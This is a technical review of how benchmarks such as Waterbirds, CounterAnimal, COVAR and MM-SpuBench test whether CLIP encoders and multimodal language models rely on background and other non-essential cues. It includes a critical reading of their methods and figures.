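# Spurious correlations in multimodal language models: how benchmarks test for reliance on non-essential attributes

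## Spurious correlations and how they reach a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. When asked whether a photograph contains a fire hydrant, it will usually be right, but its accuracy also depends on the setting. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, found that Llama-3.2, a 2024 model from Meta, recognised hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant in the picture, the model wrongly reported one seven times as often for streets as for random pictures, such as indoor scenes.

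Hydrants do stand in streets, but a street does not guarantee a hydrant. The core attribute is the property that determines the correct answer. When the question is whether an image shows a hydrant, that property is the hydrant's shape. The street is a cue, a non-essential property that goes along with the answer in the training data. The statistical link between cue and answer is a spurious correlation, and a model that relies on the cue instead of the core attribute is taking a shortcut. A spurious correlation need not be accidental. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a paper on finding such correlations, counts both coincidences and links produced by a third factor. Context can still help, since a person who sees half a red shape behind a parked car will also use the street to identify it.

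Researchers write the condition as an inequality between two probabilities. *MM-SPUBENCH* (2024) gives it for images alone, before extending it to images and text together:

p(cue | label, core) ≫ p(cue | core)

In words, among training examples with the same core features, the cue is far more probable once the label is also known. Strictly, this requires core features that leave some doubt about the label. If they determined the label, knowing it would add no information and the two sides would be equal. "Core" is therefore best understood here as partial evidence, such as an object being red and knee-high. A cue is also most useful when the evidence is partial.

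### Why ordinary tests miss shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which predates today's multimodal models, defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the arrangement, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about what they looked like.

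At least three rules fit those training pictures: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. A test set from the same source cannot distinguish these rules because they all give the same answers on it. Distinguishing them requires a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. In a well-known natural example, classifiers that recognized cows on grass failed on cows at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues also warned against expecting larger datasets to solve this problem. Ten times as many photographs of cows would still mostly show cows on grass.

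### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) turned the cow problem into a controlled test called Waterbirds. The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is "waterbird" or "landbird", and the background is the cue. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. These numbers can be used to check the inequality in its simplest form, without the core features. If 56 is 5% of the waterbirds, there are about 1,120 of them, and water is the background for roughly 26% of all the birds but 95% of the waterbirds. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds,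 so the background doesn't help predict the label.

Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them. A standard image classifier, ResNet50, scored 97.3% on average after training on the skewed set, but 60.0% on its worst group. The average is high partly because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the skewed training data. Birds on the "wrong" background therefore count for 5% of the total, and a classifier that misclassified all of them could still score 95%.

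The same test works on a model that never trained on these birds. CLIP is a family of image and text encoders that learn to match pictures with captions. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's version on Waterbirds. It correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, the figures were 90.5% on water and 99.1% on land. The unweighted average of the four figures is a respectable 87.0%, which obscures the 70.1% accuracy on the worst group. The weighting that Sagawa and colleagues use would obscure it further by raising the average to about 96%.

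Within each kind of bird, only the background differs systematically, so the drops of 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 points for landbirds measure its effect more directly. Their exact size deserves some caution because Ranasinghe and colleagues used a non-standard procedure, which compares image regions with the labels and sets aside those that match "background", and they report that results vary substantially with the wording of the labels.

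### The parts of a multimodal language model

Many multimodal language models contain CLIP. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes the standard design. A vision encoder, often a CLIP encoder, divides the image into patches and turns them into vectors. A connector, usually a small network, maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then generates the answer piece by piece from the image vectors and the words of the question. This process loses information. The encoder may have to resize or split the picture, and training against captions favours whatever captions tend to mention. The language model never receives the pixels, so if the encoder's vectors blend a hydrant with its street, later stages have little information they can use to separate the two.

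Developers usually train the encoder on captioned images and, separately, the language model on text. They then join the two and fine-tune the result on questions and answers about images. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) explains these later steps for LLaVA, a widely studied open model. Each stage has its own data, and the model can pick up a shortcut at any stage.

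#### The encoder's training images

During training CLIP has to pick the right caption for each image out of a batch. Any feature of the picture that helps with the choice is useful, and a street certainly helps to pick out a caption about a hydrant. Qu and Xie measured the effect of such pairings in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. For every pair of words a and b they computed the pointwise mutual information,

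PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

which is high when two words share captions more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They then generated 200,000 images, each of which combined an object for CLIP to recognise with some accompanying thing. CLIP's accuracy followed the PMI of the pair closely (r = 0.97), with a gap of 14 points between the top and bottom 5% of pairs. One might suspect the image generator of drawing odd pairs badly. But the effect came back, with a 10-point gap, when Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects onto real photographs. Larger encoders barely helped: from the smallest to the largest the gap shrank from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

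LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, showed a similar pattern on two sets of visual questions (r = 0.70 and r = 0.62). It also tended to answer "Yes" when a question named things that often occur together, whatever the true answer. This tendency may also come from the language model, because words that appear together in captions often appear together in its training text. Hosseini and colleagues isolated the encoder better by training simple classifiers on its output vectors, without a language model. They still found an average gap of about 6 points between images where the cues were strongest and weakest, close to the gap they measured for the full Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model from Alibaba.

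However, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that CLIP reduced the accuracy loss under natural distribution shifts by up to 75% compared with earlier classifiers. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and that larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. Some of the 6-point gap may therefore come from the classifiers that Hosseini and colleagues added, although the gap persisted for nearly all object classes when they varied the classifiers' training data.

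#### What the language model has learned about the world

A model asked about the colour of bananas that are visibly not yellow may still answer "yellow". *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that measures how far the words of the question push the model towards the answer it would give from text alone, minus how far the image pushes it the other way. The paper pooled the answers of nine models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL, on a test of such language habits and sorted the answers into ten equal bins by score. Accuracy fell from 96% in the least language-driven bin to 15% in the most. Part of this drop comes from the test material, because an answer close to the text-only one is almost certain to be wrong when the picture contradicts common knowledge. On ordinary pictures of bananas, the same habit would give the right answer and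 go unnoticed.

Hosseini and colleagues gave a cruder demonstration by asking models about objects in completely black pictures, where no visual cue could explain a report that the object was present. Qwen2-VL reported the object 6.6% of the time on one set of object classes, Llama-3.2 did so 4.9% of the time, and LLaVA-1.6 never did.

#### Later fine-tuning

There is less evidence on fine-tuning. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ordinary visual questions and then tested them on synthetic images that contained a misleading cue. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 41.92% to 38.24%, but that of Llama-3.2-11B rose from 39.20% to 51.36%. The test had only about 250 images, so the fall amounts to about nine questions. Fine-tuning can evidently change how much a model relies on cues, but these two results do not establish that ordinary fine-tuning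 makes the reliance worse.

### Why the older tests do not carry over

Waterbirds works because researchers can build a skew into the classifier's training data and remove it at test time. A multimodal language model has already been trained on web data, and people use it "zero-shot", with no further training for the task. Yang and colleagues point out that a skewed training set has no effect on a model used this way, and that nobody can label web-scale data thoroughly enough to find the skews the model did learn from. *SPELUNKA* notes that most methods for detecting spurious correlations also assume a defined classification task. Zhou and colleagues conclude that zero-shot tests are mainly open to shortcuts in the meaning of the question itself. That seems right for statistical patterns peculiar to the benchmark, which the model has had no chance to learn, but it can still rely on patterns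 from its pretraining data, as the hydrant example shows.

One can of course run the old images through the new models, and Hosseini and colleagues did. CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair goes with being female, turned out to be nearly useless. Sagawa and colleagues' trained classifier had scored 41.1% on its worst group there, whereas Qwen2-VL was right about more than 96% of the blond men without any training, and many of its disagreements with the labels concerned hair whose colour people could not agree on either. Waterbirds produced larger differences (accuracy in percent):

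| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.6 | 81.4 | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 59.3 | 13.2 | 77.4 | 99.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 94.3 | 79.9 | 39.0 | 70.9 |

The backgrounds clearly change the models' answers, but the effect may not be as strong in real photographs, because a cut-out bird pasted onto a lake looks odd and that alone may cause errors. Worst-group accuracy is also harder to interpret when the answer is "yes" or "no", because it combines the effect of the background with a model's tendency to favour one answer. LLaVA-1.6 leans towards "no" and misses 41% of the waterbirds even on water, while Llama-3.2 leans towards "yes" and reports a waterbird for 29% of the landbirds on land. The difference in accuracy between two backgrounds for the same kind of bird is a closer measure of the background's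 effect.

Researchers have no training set to skew, so they have to separate the cue from the core attribute in the test material. They can search existing photographs for objects with and without their usual surroundings, as in the hydrant comparison. These images are real, but a warehouse also differs from a street in lighting and viewing distance. Researchers can also start from a model's errors. *MM-SPUBENCH* uses images that CLIP misclassifies, and Yang and colleagues began with wrong answers from GPT-4o. This approach finds cues that nobody would have guessed, but it makes the test hard by construction.

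Editing examples gives tighter control because it can change a cue without changing how the caption relates to the image. *PragMatch* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if a caption is sarcastic about its image, adds or masks cues in this way. Injecting a few words lowered LLaVA-v1.6-7B's accuracy on unrelated caption-image pairs from 85.9% to as little as 9.4%.

The remaining method is to remove the image and see which questions a model still answers correctly. *MMGist* (2026) did this with five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and measured a text-only accuracy of 51.2% on MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge. A score that holds up without the image does not necessarily reflect knowledge. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) ran the same control on Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and found that many of the scores that held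 up came from a model giving the same answer every time, which happened to match a frequent label.

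## CounterAnimal: animals against usual and unusual backgrounds

CounterAnimal is a set of 13,100 real animal photographs. They avoid the odd look of birds pasted onto lakes, but they can differ in much more than the background. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced the set in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* because they doubted CLIP's reputation for robustness. That reputation rested largely on tests with variants of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had long used to train image classifiers. The variants target cues that ImageNet classifiers pick up. CLIP learned from captioned web images, which contain different regularities, so it could do well on those tests and still rely on other cues. Its training data may also have included the test images, or others much like them.

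### How CLIP's own accuracy shaped the test

Wang and colleagues took animal names from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed photographs that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, and those in which the animal was mostly hidden. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand, using categories such as water, snow, grass, sky and tree, and excluded photographs whose backgrounds were hard to categorise.

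In the last step, Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M) to classify each photograph among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. They kept the 45 animals for which the model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became an animal's "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its "hard" group. Later papers often call these groups "common" and "counter". There are 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. Polar bears, for example, are easy on snow (97.6% correct) and hard on grass (70.9%), while vultures are easy in the sky (87.8%) and hard in trees (41.8%).

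The rule selected hard backgrounds for low accuracy, which does not guarantee that they are unusual. Wang and colleagues checked this by counting backgrounds among the 100 closest matches for each animal in LAION-5B, a larger dataset related to LAION-400M. The easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals in their table. They counted 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass, but arctic foxes appeared slightly more often on grass, their hard background, than on snow.

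Selecting backgrounds by accuracy also guarantees a gap for the model used to select them. Even if backgrounds had no effect, accuracy would vary between groups of photographs, by chance or because the animals were further away in some of them, and comparing the highest and lowest groups would show a drop. The results for other models are therefore more informative.

### The drops, and what reduced them

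In the names below, the letters show the encoder's size (B, L and bigG, from smallest to largest), and the number is the width of its image patches in pixels. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over the 45 animals.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (the sorting model) | LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's own | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 |
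| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's own | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's own | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 |
| ResNet-50 classifier | ImageNet | 81.44 | 66.07 | 15.37 |
| ViT-B/16 classifier | ImageNet | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |

Every CLIP model did worse on the hard photographs, though larger encoders generally lost less accuracy. More data alone made little difference. Moving from LAION-400M to the much larger LAION-2B reduced the drop for ViT-B/16 only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Better data, such as the strictly filtered DataComp-1B, helped more.

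Surprisingly, ImageNet classifiers often lost less accuracy than CLIP models of the same design, but this ranking depends on which model sorts the photographs. When Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the sorting model, the drop for the ImageNet ViT-B/16 rose from 10.0 to 18.4 points, while the drop for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 stayed at about 17. This supports their criticism of the older tests, but the same criticism applies to their own. They also acknowledge some overfitting to the sorting model and its prompt. When they replaced the single prompt "A photo of ..." with an average over 80 prompts, the sorting model's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. One other CLIP model was 9 points more accurate on the "hard" beaver photographs than on the "easy" ones.

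Wang and colleagues also tested two full multimodal language models, which had to choose among the 20 class names that were most confusing for the sorting model. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 40.1% on usual backgrounds to 30.1% on unusual ones, and MiniGPT4's fell from 48.0% to 39.7%. On the same task, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 86.4% to 72.1%. The language models lost fewer percentage points than CLIP, but LLaVA lost a quarter of its correct answers, compared with a sixth for CLIP. The models date from 2021 to 2023, so these results are best treated as historical.

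### Does CLIP's training objective protect it?

One might hope that learning from captions teaches a model what an object is, and so protects it from cues. Wang and colleagues argue that it does not, and begin with a simplified linear model of CLIP's training. Each image has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The core feature varies around y with variance σ². The cue varies around μa, where μ is its strength and a equals y with probability p. They assume that the cue is less noisy than the core feature, that p is close to 1, and that

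μ ≥ (σ² + 2) / 2

Then, on images where the cue contradicts the label, the model's error rate is at least 1 − Φ(κ), apart from a term that vanishes as the training set grows. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is a fraction with a positive denominator and the numerator σ² + 2 − 2μp. As p approaches 1, the assumption about μ makes this numerator zero or negative. Φ(κ) is then at most one half, so the model does no better than chance.

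The theorem shows that CLIP's objective can produce a shortcut, but it does not compare CLIP with ordinary supervised training. To compare the two, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on nine classes of objects, with a background colour that matched the class 80% of the time, and then tested them with different colours. A ResNet-50 encoder's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 0.8% with CLIP's objective, and from 94.4% to 5.3% with ordinary supervised training. Naming the colour in the caption, which might have helped the model separate it from the object, did not help. A ViT-B/16 kept 21% accuracy with CLIP's objective, against 1.3% with supervised training, but only when the captions left out the colour.

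This is decent evidence that the objective does not reliably protect the model when the data are heavily skewed. It is weaker evidence about web-scale training, where the skews are weaker and far more varied. Before fine-tuning, the same ResNet-50 lost only 1.3 points when the colours changed.

### The objection: most errors concern the animal

CounterAnimal's accuracy drop measures reliance on backgrounds only if the hard photographs are hard because of their backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) disputes that they are. Flamingos, for instance, are easy to recognize in water and hard in the sky, but a flying flamingo also has a different shape from a wading one, so errors could come from the pose rather than the sky.

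To find out which part of an image drives a prediction, they developed a method called Cluster-based Concept Importance. It starts from the vectors that CLIP computes for the patches of an image and groups similar patches into clusters, so that the animal might form one cluster and the water another. It then hides one cluster at a time by blocking attention to its patches in every layer of the encoder. The rest of the image stays as it was, which avoids the artificial black or blurred areas that other masking methods introduce. If s is the original similarity between the image and a class name, and s_k is the similarity with cluster k hidden, the weight of the cluster is

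w_k = (s − s_k) / Σ_j (s − s_j)

The weights form a heatmap of the regions that support the prediction. In a standard check, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise. CLIP's accuracy fell faster with this ranking than with those from competing methods.

For each wrong answer, they computed the heatmap for the class CLIP chose and compared it with an automatically generated outline of the object. If the heatmap mainly overlapped with the background, they counted the error as background-driven. For the other errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the chosen class and the true class look alike.

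CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The proportion of background-driven errors was almost the same in both groups, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a jaguar taken for a cheetah, made up 60.4%. The 60.4% must be a share of the errors, since CLIP got most of the photographs right, and the other two figures presumably are too. If so, background-driven errors affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which would explain 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates, or about a tenth.

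But this way of sorting errors probably understates the role of backgrounds. Jaguars and cheetahs look similar, so a grassy background could lead a model to label a jaguar "cheetah" even when most of the evidence for that label comes from the animal's spots. The heatmap would then highlight mainly the animal, and the error would count as a confusion between species.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, ran a more direct test. They cut the animals out of the CounterAnimal photographs, placed them on plain grey and cropped the result. If the backgrounds had caused the whole gap between the groups, it should have disappeared. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, it shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Some of that reduction may come from the cropping, which also makes the animals more similar in size. For two models trained on filtered data, the gap hardly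 changed. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the background is a factor, but that the photographs in the hard group may be roughly 8 to 10 points harder regardless of background.

*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, still follows the original interpretation that the drop is a sign CLIP partly bases its predictions on the background. That interpretation is defensible, but the size of the drop does not measure how much CLIP relies on the background.

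### COVAR: the same object on twenty backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues proposed a replacement called COVAR, which changes one thing at a time about the same photograph. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including zebras, slugs, stoves and submarines. Emu2, an image-editing model, placed each object on 20 backgrounds, including a living room, a desert, a beach and a railway track. They then made 11 more versions of each of these 33,000 images: four with the object at a different scale, two from a different viewpoint, two flipped, and one each shifted, cropped and rotated. This gave 396,000 images in total.

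CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the 33,000 background edits than on the original photographs. Accuracy dropped little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live along streams). Background-driven errors made up 15.6% of errors, up from 6.7% on CounterAnimal. Some wrong answers closely fit the new scene. For example, when the new background was railway tracks, CLIP often answered "locomotive", "bullet train" or "freight car".

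Shrinking the object had the largest effect on the share of background-driven errors. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 52.2% on the background edits to 25.0% on the scale edits, and this share rose to 33.9%. A model would plausibly rely more on the background when the object is small, but a small object also leaves more background for a heatmap to overlap with, so part of the rise may come from the measurement. New viewpoints lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but barely changed the share.

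COVAR gives less support to the idea that larger models rely less on backgrounds. On the background edits, OpenAI's small ViT-B/32 was wrong 52.1% of the time, and the background caused 14.0% of those errors. The much larger ViT-bigG was wrong 38.4% of the time, and the background caused 17.8% of those errors. Both models therefore got about 7% of all images wrong because of the background, and the larger model's advantage came almost entirely from making fewer errors of other kinds.

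#### Could the editing itself lower accuracy?

Because the comparison is with unedited photographs, the 23.78-point difference includes the effect of any changes Emu2 made to the object. Agarwal and colleagues instructed it to edit only the background and keep the subject intact, but image generators do not always follow such instructions. *ImageNet-E* (2023), an earlier benchmark of edited photographs, used a stricter procedure that restored the original object at every generation step. The paper also warns that generation can change a background that should stay the same.

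A control would show how much this matters. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) pairs each type of edit with an image that goes through the same processing but keeps its original scene. Agarwal and colleagues describe no such control, but COVAR's images could provide a rough one because every object appears on all 20 backgrounds, including familiar ones. Comparing edited camels in the desert with edited camels in a living room would cancel out any damage that all edits share.

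Some classes lost almost no accuracy, which is evidence against the editing harming all classes equally. It could still harm images of lizards more than images of warplanes, because CLIP has to tell similar lizards apart by fine details. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 got 47.8% of the background edits wrong, and 15.6% of those errors, or 7.5% of all the edited images, were labeled as caused by the background. Even if the original photographs had produced no such errors, this would account for less than a third of the 23.78-point drop.

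Either explanation for the rest of COVAR's drop weakens part of the case against CounterAnimal. If editing blurred the details that separate similar classes, the drop overstates the effect of backgrounds. If the new backgrounds did cause most of the drop, the masking method misses much of their influence, and its 7.26% estimate for CounterAnimal's hard group is also too low.

### What the dispute leaves standing

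Both sides accept that backgrounds affect CLIP's answers, but they disagree about how much. Estimates of the share of CounterAnimal's accuracy gap that backgrounds cause range from about a tenth to two fifths, depending on the method and the model. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on backgrounds. It is also a poor way to compare that reliance between models, because a larger encoder may lose less accuracy simply by being better at telling similar animals apart.

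More recent work indicates that the weakness persists. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer encoder of a similar type, on Waterbirds without further training. Worst-group accuracy was about 51% for both. They then fine-tuned the encoders to give an object the same vector whatever the background. A simple classifier on top of the fine-tuned encoder scored above 90% on its worst group, even when its own training data contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. At least in that setting, much of the problem came from how the encoder represents backgrounds.

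## MM-SpuBench: questions on nine types of spurious correlation

CounterAnimal and COVAR focus on backgrounds, and most of their results are for CLIP alone. MM-SpuBench tests complete multimodal language models with 2,400 multiple-choice questions about images, covering nine types of cue. Wenqian Ye, Guangtao Zheng and colleagues introduced it in *MM-SPUBENCH*, a 2024 workshop paper that was revised in 2026. Most of the published scores are for models from 2023 and 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest.

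### Does a skewed encoder make a skewed model?

Ye and colleagues define multimodal spurious bias by adding text to their inequality for images. Let c be the object, z the cue, x the object's core features in the image, and y its core features in the text. The bias exists when

p(z | x, y, c) ≫ p(z | x, y)

For a hydrant, x might be a red, knee-high shape, y a few words that describe such a thing, and z the street.

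Their proposition derives this inequality from two conditions. In the vision encoder's training data, the label makes the cue much more probable. In the language model's training data, it makes hardly any difference:

p(z | x, c) ≫ p(z | x)

p(z | y, c) ≈ p(z | y)

If the proposition is right, a skew in the image data is enough to bias the combined model, even when the text is neutral.

The proof uses Bayes' rule to split each side into an image part and a text part. Suppose that x and y are independent for a given object, and also for a given object and cue. Then

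p(z | x, y, c) = p(z | x, c) p(z | y, c) / p(z | c)

The other side splits in the same way if x and y are also independent overall and for a given cue:

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) p(z | y) / p(z)

At this point the published derivation replaces p(z | c) with p(z). Both sides then have the same denominator, the text parts nearly cancel, and the skew in the images carries over in full.

That replacement is either a mistake or a very strong extra assumption. It implies that the cue is no more common around the object than anywhere else, so that hydrants would appear in streets no more often than teapots do. With the correct denominator, the ratio of the left side to the right is

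[p(z | x, c) / p(z | x)] × [p(z) / p(z | c)]

If streets appear in 20% of all images and 80% of hydrant images, the second bracket is one quarter, which would cancel a fourfold skew in the encoder's data.

The overall independence of x and y is also hard to accept. Pictures of hydrants usually come with text about hydrants, which is why captioned images are useful for training. If the text contains the word "hydrant", the label adds nothing to it, so the language condition holds exactly. The image condition can hold too, because a red, knee-high shape might be something else. But anyone who has both the picture and the word already knows the label, so the two sides of the multimodal inequality are equal and there is no bias in the defined sense. The two stated conditions are therefore not sufficient for bias.

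The language condition is doubtful for another reason, which is that people who write about hydrants also mention streets. Qwen2-VL's tendency to report objects in black pictures shows that language models also have priors of their own. This barely weakens the conclusion, since text skewed towards the same cue would normally strengthen the bias. A more technical problem is that the derivation treats the two conditions as a single probability distribution, although they describe different training sets.

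The underlying idea is still plausible. Hosseini and colleagues measured similar gaps in an encoder's output and in a full model, which supports the idea better than the proposition does.

### The nine types

The monitor, cork and sandal examples below come from CLIP errors that Ye and colleagues describe. The others are only illustrations.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Background | A monitor passes for a soap dispenser or desk lamp because of what surrounds it |
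| Texture and noise | A cushion with a woven cover passes for a basket |
| Co-occurring objects | A cork passes for a wine bottle or a wine glass |
| Relative size | A toy car close to the camera passes for a real one |
| Colour | An orange ball passes for a piece of fruit |
| Orientation | A chair on its back passes for a stepladder |
| Lighting and shadows | A plate with a long shadow passes for a frying pan |
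| Perspective and angle | A bucket seen from above passes for a plate |
| Shape | A sandal passes for a measuring cup or a hairclip |

An image can have up to two types of spurious correlation, and Ye and colleagues attribute the errors on the sandal to both its orientation and its shape. They also give shape and colour as examples of core attributes, so it is debatable whether all nine types are spurious.

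### From a misclassified image to a question

Most of the images come from ObjectNet, according to *The Multimodal Spurious Benchmark (MM-SpuBench)*, the data card for the public release. ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs of objects from 313 classes, taken with deliberately varied rotations, backgrounds and viewpoints. The other images come from four variants of ImageNet. One contains paintings, toys, origami and other renditions of objects, and another contains black-and-white sketches. The third contains unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and the fourth contains ordinary photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather effects added.

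Ye and colleagues used a CLIP model (ViT-L/14, with 336-pixel images) to select images from these sets. They kept an image if CLIP ranked its true class outside the top k classes but within a larger top l. The lower limit, k, ensures that CLIP misclassified every selected image. The upper limit, l, presumably excludes images in which the object is unrecognisable or the label is wrong. The full collection has 10,773 images and 2,400 questions, but the public release lists 2,400 images, one for each question.

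GPT-4 models did most of the remaining work. Suppose that a photograph shows a boot on a bathroom floor, and that CLIP prefers "waste bin" and "bucket" to "boot". The procedure would then run as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the image, the true label and CLIP's wrong labels. From the true label it derives up to five core attributes, such as a thick sole, laces and a tall shaft.
2. From the wrong labels it derives up to five spurious attributes, such as the tiled floor and the bathtub.
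3. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, assigns one or two of the nine types. Here it might choose background and co-occurring objects.
4. GPT-4V writes a question that may mention neither the label nor the core attributes. It has to identify the boot by its position or surroundings, for instance by asking what stands on the tiles beside the bathtub.
5. It adds one correct option, based on the core attributes, and three wrong ones. The prompt asks for wrong options that are "as misleading as possible", so a waste bin, a bucket and a toilet brush would do well.

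A model should choose the boot if it recognises the laces and the sole. The question is meant to provoke the wrong answer, the waste bin, which a model may choose if it registers only a dark, upright object in a bathroom. Ye and colleagues then filtered out questions that conflicted with human knowledge, and the revised version of their paper describes the dataset as human-verified.

The weakest step is inferring a cue from a wrong label. CLIP's answer "waste bin" shows what it confused the boot with, but not why. The bathroom may have misled it, or the boot may look like a bin from that angle. GPT-4's list of spurious attributes is a reasonable guess at the cause, but the procedure never tests it by removing the tiles or the bathtub. The question also mentions the surroundings, so a model that answers wrongly may be relying on the bathroom in the picture, the word "bathtub" in the question,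 or both.

### What the 2024 models scored

The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models that Ye and colleagues tested. The version of LLaVA-v1.6 shown has a 13-billion-parameter language model. One can infer the number of questions of each type from the percentages. For example, nearly all the lighting scores are multiples of 1/53, which suggests 53 lighting questions. The counts add up to more than 2,400 because many questions belong to two types.

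| Type | Questions (inferred) | GPT-4V | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLaVA-v1.6-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1,349 | 83.58 | 80.43 | 60.12 | 51.96 |
| Texture and noise | 636 | 82.39 | 76.10 | 55.35 | 50.16 |
| Co-occurring objects | 520 | 85.33 | 83.65 | 63.46 | 54.04 |
| Shape | 261 | 73.36 | 67.82 | 54.79 | 45.21 |
| Colour | 246 | 72.65 | 66.67 | 53.25 | 47.97 |
| Relative size | 179 | 67.60 | 64.80 | 50.28 | 37.99 |
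| Perspective and angle | 81 | 70.37 | 70.37 | 48.15 | 39.51 |
| Orientation | 70 | 81.43 | 82.86 | 62.86 | 41.43 |
| Lighting and shadows | 53 | 84.91 | 83.02 | 60.38 | 64.15 |
| Average | | 80.90 | 77.18 | 58.06 | 50.12 |

All four models found relative size and perspective harder than backgrounds. Ye and colleagues also list colour among the types that models handle better, but their figures contradict this. Colour ranks seventh of the nine types for GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and eighth for Claude 3 Opus. They may have mixed up the abbreviations "Col." and "CO", since the statement would fit co-occurring objects.

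The small categories allow only rough comparisons. The lighting category has 53 questions, so GPT-4V's score there has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, compared with about 2 points for backgrounds. More than half of all questions carry the background label, so the average mostly reflects backgrounds, textures and neighbouring objects. A poor score on perspective would lower the average very little.

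Differences in scores between types are also hard to attribute to spurious cues, because judging an object's size or recognising it from an odd angle is difficult even when nothing in the picture is misleading. The lower scores for relative size may therefore reflect weak spatial perception, and Ye and colleagues suggest that models struggle with complex visual relationships.

#### Why a score near chance is not a sign of shortcuts

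Several small open models scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing. InstructBLIP scored 22.59%, MiniGPT4-v2 25.12% and Qwen-VL 28.82%, all with language models of about 7 billion parameters. LLaVA v1.5 and v1.6 models of that size did slightly better, at 33.71% and 32.59%.

These results are weak evidence of reliance on cues. GPT-4V wrote the wrong options to attract models that follow the cue, so a model that always followed it would score far below 25%. A score close to chance is more typical of a model that guesses, tends to pick a certain letter, or fails to answer in the required form. Ye and colleagues shuffled the options so that a bias toward one letter would not distort the scores, and wrote separate prompts for different models because some had trouble producing a valid choice.

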